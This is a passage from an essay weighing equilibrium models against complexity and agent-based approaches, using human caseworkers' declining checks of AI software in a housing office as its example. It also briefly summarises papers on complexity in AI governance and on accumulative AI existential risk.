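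The same equation can produce long transients, in which a system seems to have settled but hasn't. If *r* is 1.01, there is no steady state, but the system takes about 30 units of time to escape. For about 25 of those units, *y* stays between −0.3 and 0.3, so an observer would probably conclude that it had come to rest. Ecologists call this the ghost of a steady state. In *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018), Alan Hastings and colleagues warn that an ecosystem can seem stable for many generations and then change abruptly, even though its environment hasn't changed. Galla and Farmer saw the reverse in some of their games, where play followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled.

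Long transients weaken the practical case for equilibrium even where the theory is correct, as do the long waits in Young's model. But we should be careful about applying any of this to institutions. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review across several disciplines, reports that critics think researchers on "social tipping points" use the term too freely. Because the equation doesn't provide the rates, a researcher who wanted to show rate-dependent tipping in a housing office would have to measure how fast the office can adapt and how fast it needs to.

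### A list that nobody can complete

The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the most radical objection. A game needs a list of possible actions, and Kauffman argues that for living things and economies no such list can exist in advance. With Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, he gave the example of the swim bladder, which evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once fish had swim bladders, a bacterium could evolve to live in one, but nobody could have listed that possibility before swim bladders existed. Kauffman and several co-authors later applied the argument to business, where people keep using things in ways their makers never considered.

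The housing office is a modest example. In its first year, a theorist would have listed two actions, checking a file and skipping the check. The list would not have included confirming a day's decisions in one batch, because the software had no button for it. Batch confirmation isn't clearly either of the two original actions.

Arthur writes that equations work well for changing quantities within fixed categories but badly for new categories. He prefers to describe change as a series of steps, as biologists do when they explain how new species arise. Computers can carry out some of these steps. In 1991, Kristian Lindgren ran a tournament in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma copied themselves, mutated and developed longer memories. New strategies kept appearing that exploited the old ones. In many runs, one complicated strategy eventually resisted all the others, while in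 other runs the competition never ended. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had a computer build complicated logic circuits by combining simpler ones at random.

However, Lindgren's strategies could only play the prisoner's dilemma, and Arthur and Polak's program could only build circuits. The programmers had fixed the rules that generated the results, even though they hadn't listed every result. If Kauffman is right that nobody can state the possibilities in advance, his argument counts against simulations as well as games. It may justify modesty about all formal models, but it gives no reason to prefer one kind to another.

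A theorist can also manage without a complete list of possibilities. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the world shifts by some amount, and the cause can be a fall in rents or an invention nobody has thought of yet. Game theorists have also built models in which players are unaware of some of their options and discover them later. Neither approach lets a theorist predict the new option, but both can show how people prepare for surprises, for example by delegating. That may be enough for some purposes, but not when a new option changes what people want or what they think the task is.

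### What equilibrium still does well

J. Doyne Farmer, who helped run the learning experiments, is a physicist and a prominent critic of equilibrium economics. He nevertheless wrote a balanced assessment of it with the economist John Geanakoplos, *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2009). They credit equilibrium models with needing few assumptions. A theorist specifies what people want and what they can do, and derives their behaviour from that instead of guessing at their habits. This is an advantage when a policy changes, because habits may change too.

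Without equilibrium, the theorist has to choose from a great many possible rules of behaviour. Arthur acknowledges the complaint that one could pick whatever rules give the desired result, and he answers that the aim should be realistic rules. But realism can be hard to check. Real share prices, for example, have quiet and turbulent periods. In Arthur's artificial market, this happens because some investors discover better forecasts and the rest have to readjust. Galla and Farmer got a similar pattern from random games between two players, without any price forecasts. Since both models reproduce the pattern, we can't use it to determine which explanation is correct.

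Prediction is a better test, and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who follow rules, have begun to pass it. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported in 2023 that a detailed model of the Austrian economy could compete with standard forecasting methods. They had decades of national statistics to set it up, but there is no comparable record of how caseworkers or programmers check AI systems. Someone simulating drifting oversight could therefore fit the model to their own expectations much more easily.

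Arthur also argues that equilibrium thinking leads economists to overlook exploitation, because someone who assumes that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour won't look for people who are about to game the system. He cites the traders who manipulated California's electricity market after the state relaxed its rules. This is a fair criticism of someone who assumes that the old behaviour will continue under new rules. But a good way to discover how people will exploit a rule is to solve the game that the rule creates. If the city rewards caseworkers for clearing files and never audits them, for example, we can predict with very little game theory that they will rush through the files.

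Equilibrium models can also include adjustment, as Gieczewski's model of tax cuts and the model of declining shared knowledge show. But the tax model requires voters to foresee a great deal. Huang and Vishnoi's learner foresees nothing, so it may be closer to caseworkers who don't see where their habits are leading.

### Complexity science in AI governance

In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen apply these ideas to AI policy. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings behave like other complex systems, and point to sudden growth, feedback loops (for example, when developers train models on the output of other models) and failures that could spread through connected infrastructure. They recommend that governments take early measures that can be scaled up later, design institutions that can adapt, and agree in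 advance on levels of risk that will trigger a response.

This is sensible advice under great uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on whether institutions are out of equilibrium. Kolt and colleagues argue mainly from examples and from comparisons with fields such as public health and climate change. The features they list are also compatible with equilibrium. For example, the knowledge-collapse model has feedback and a sudden threshold, and every person in it plays a best response.

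The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI system with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh presents this as a possibility that deserves study and illustrates it with a scenario. She does not try to measure how close any society is to such a collapse.

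Her account closely resembles Greif and Laitin's explanation of Genoa, where an outside event exposed a weakness that had been growing for years. If trust and resilience are quasi-parameters, equilibrium analysis can describe every stage of her account until the collapse, though she may still be right about the danger.

Some work from 2026 is more formal, but the models by Sahoo and by Park, Kim and Han largely assume lasting losses instead of showing that they occur. De Marzo and colleagues come closest to a demonstration, since they based their predictions on measured behaviour. But they measured how groups of AI agents that share opinions move between fairly stable states, and did not study institutions.

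To learn more about the housing offices, a government could keep the AI software unchanged for three years in a random half of them and update the rest as usual. If checking immediately stopped falling in the first group but kept falling in the second, the caseworkers had probably been following a moving steady state quite closely. If checking kept falling in both groups, the offices were still adjusting to software they had used for years. That continued decline alone wouldn't rule out strategic equilibrium, because skill can keep fading while everyone makes their best choice. Researchers would also have to find out whether individual caseworkers would do better, by their own standards, if they checked more or less than they do.
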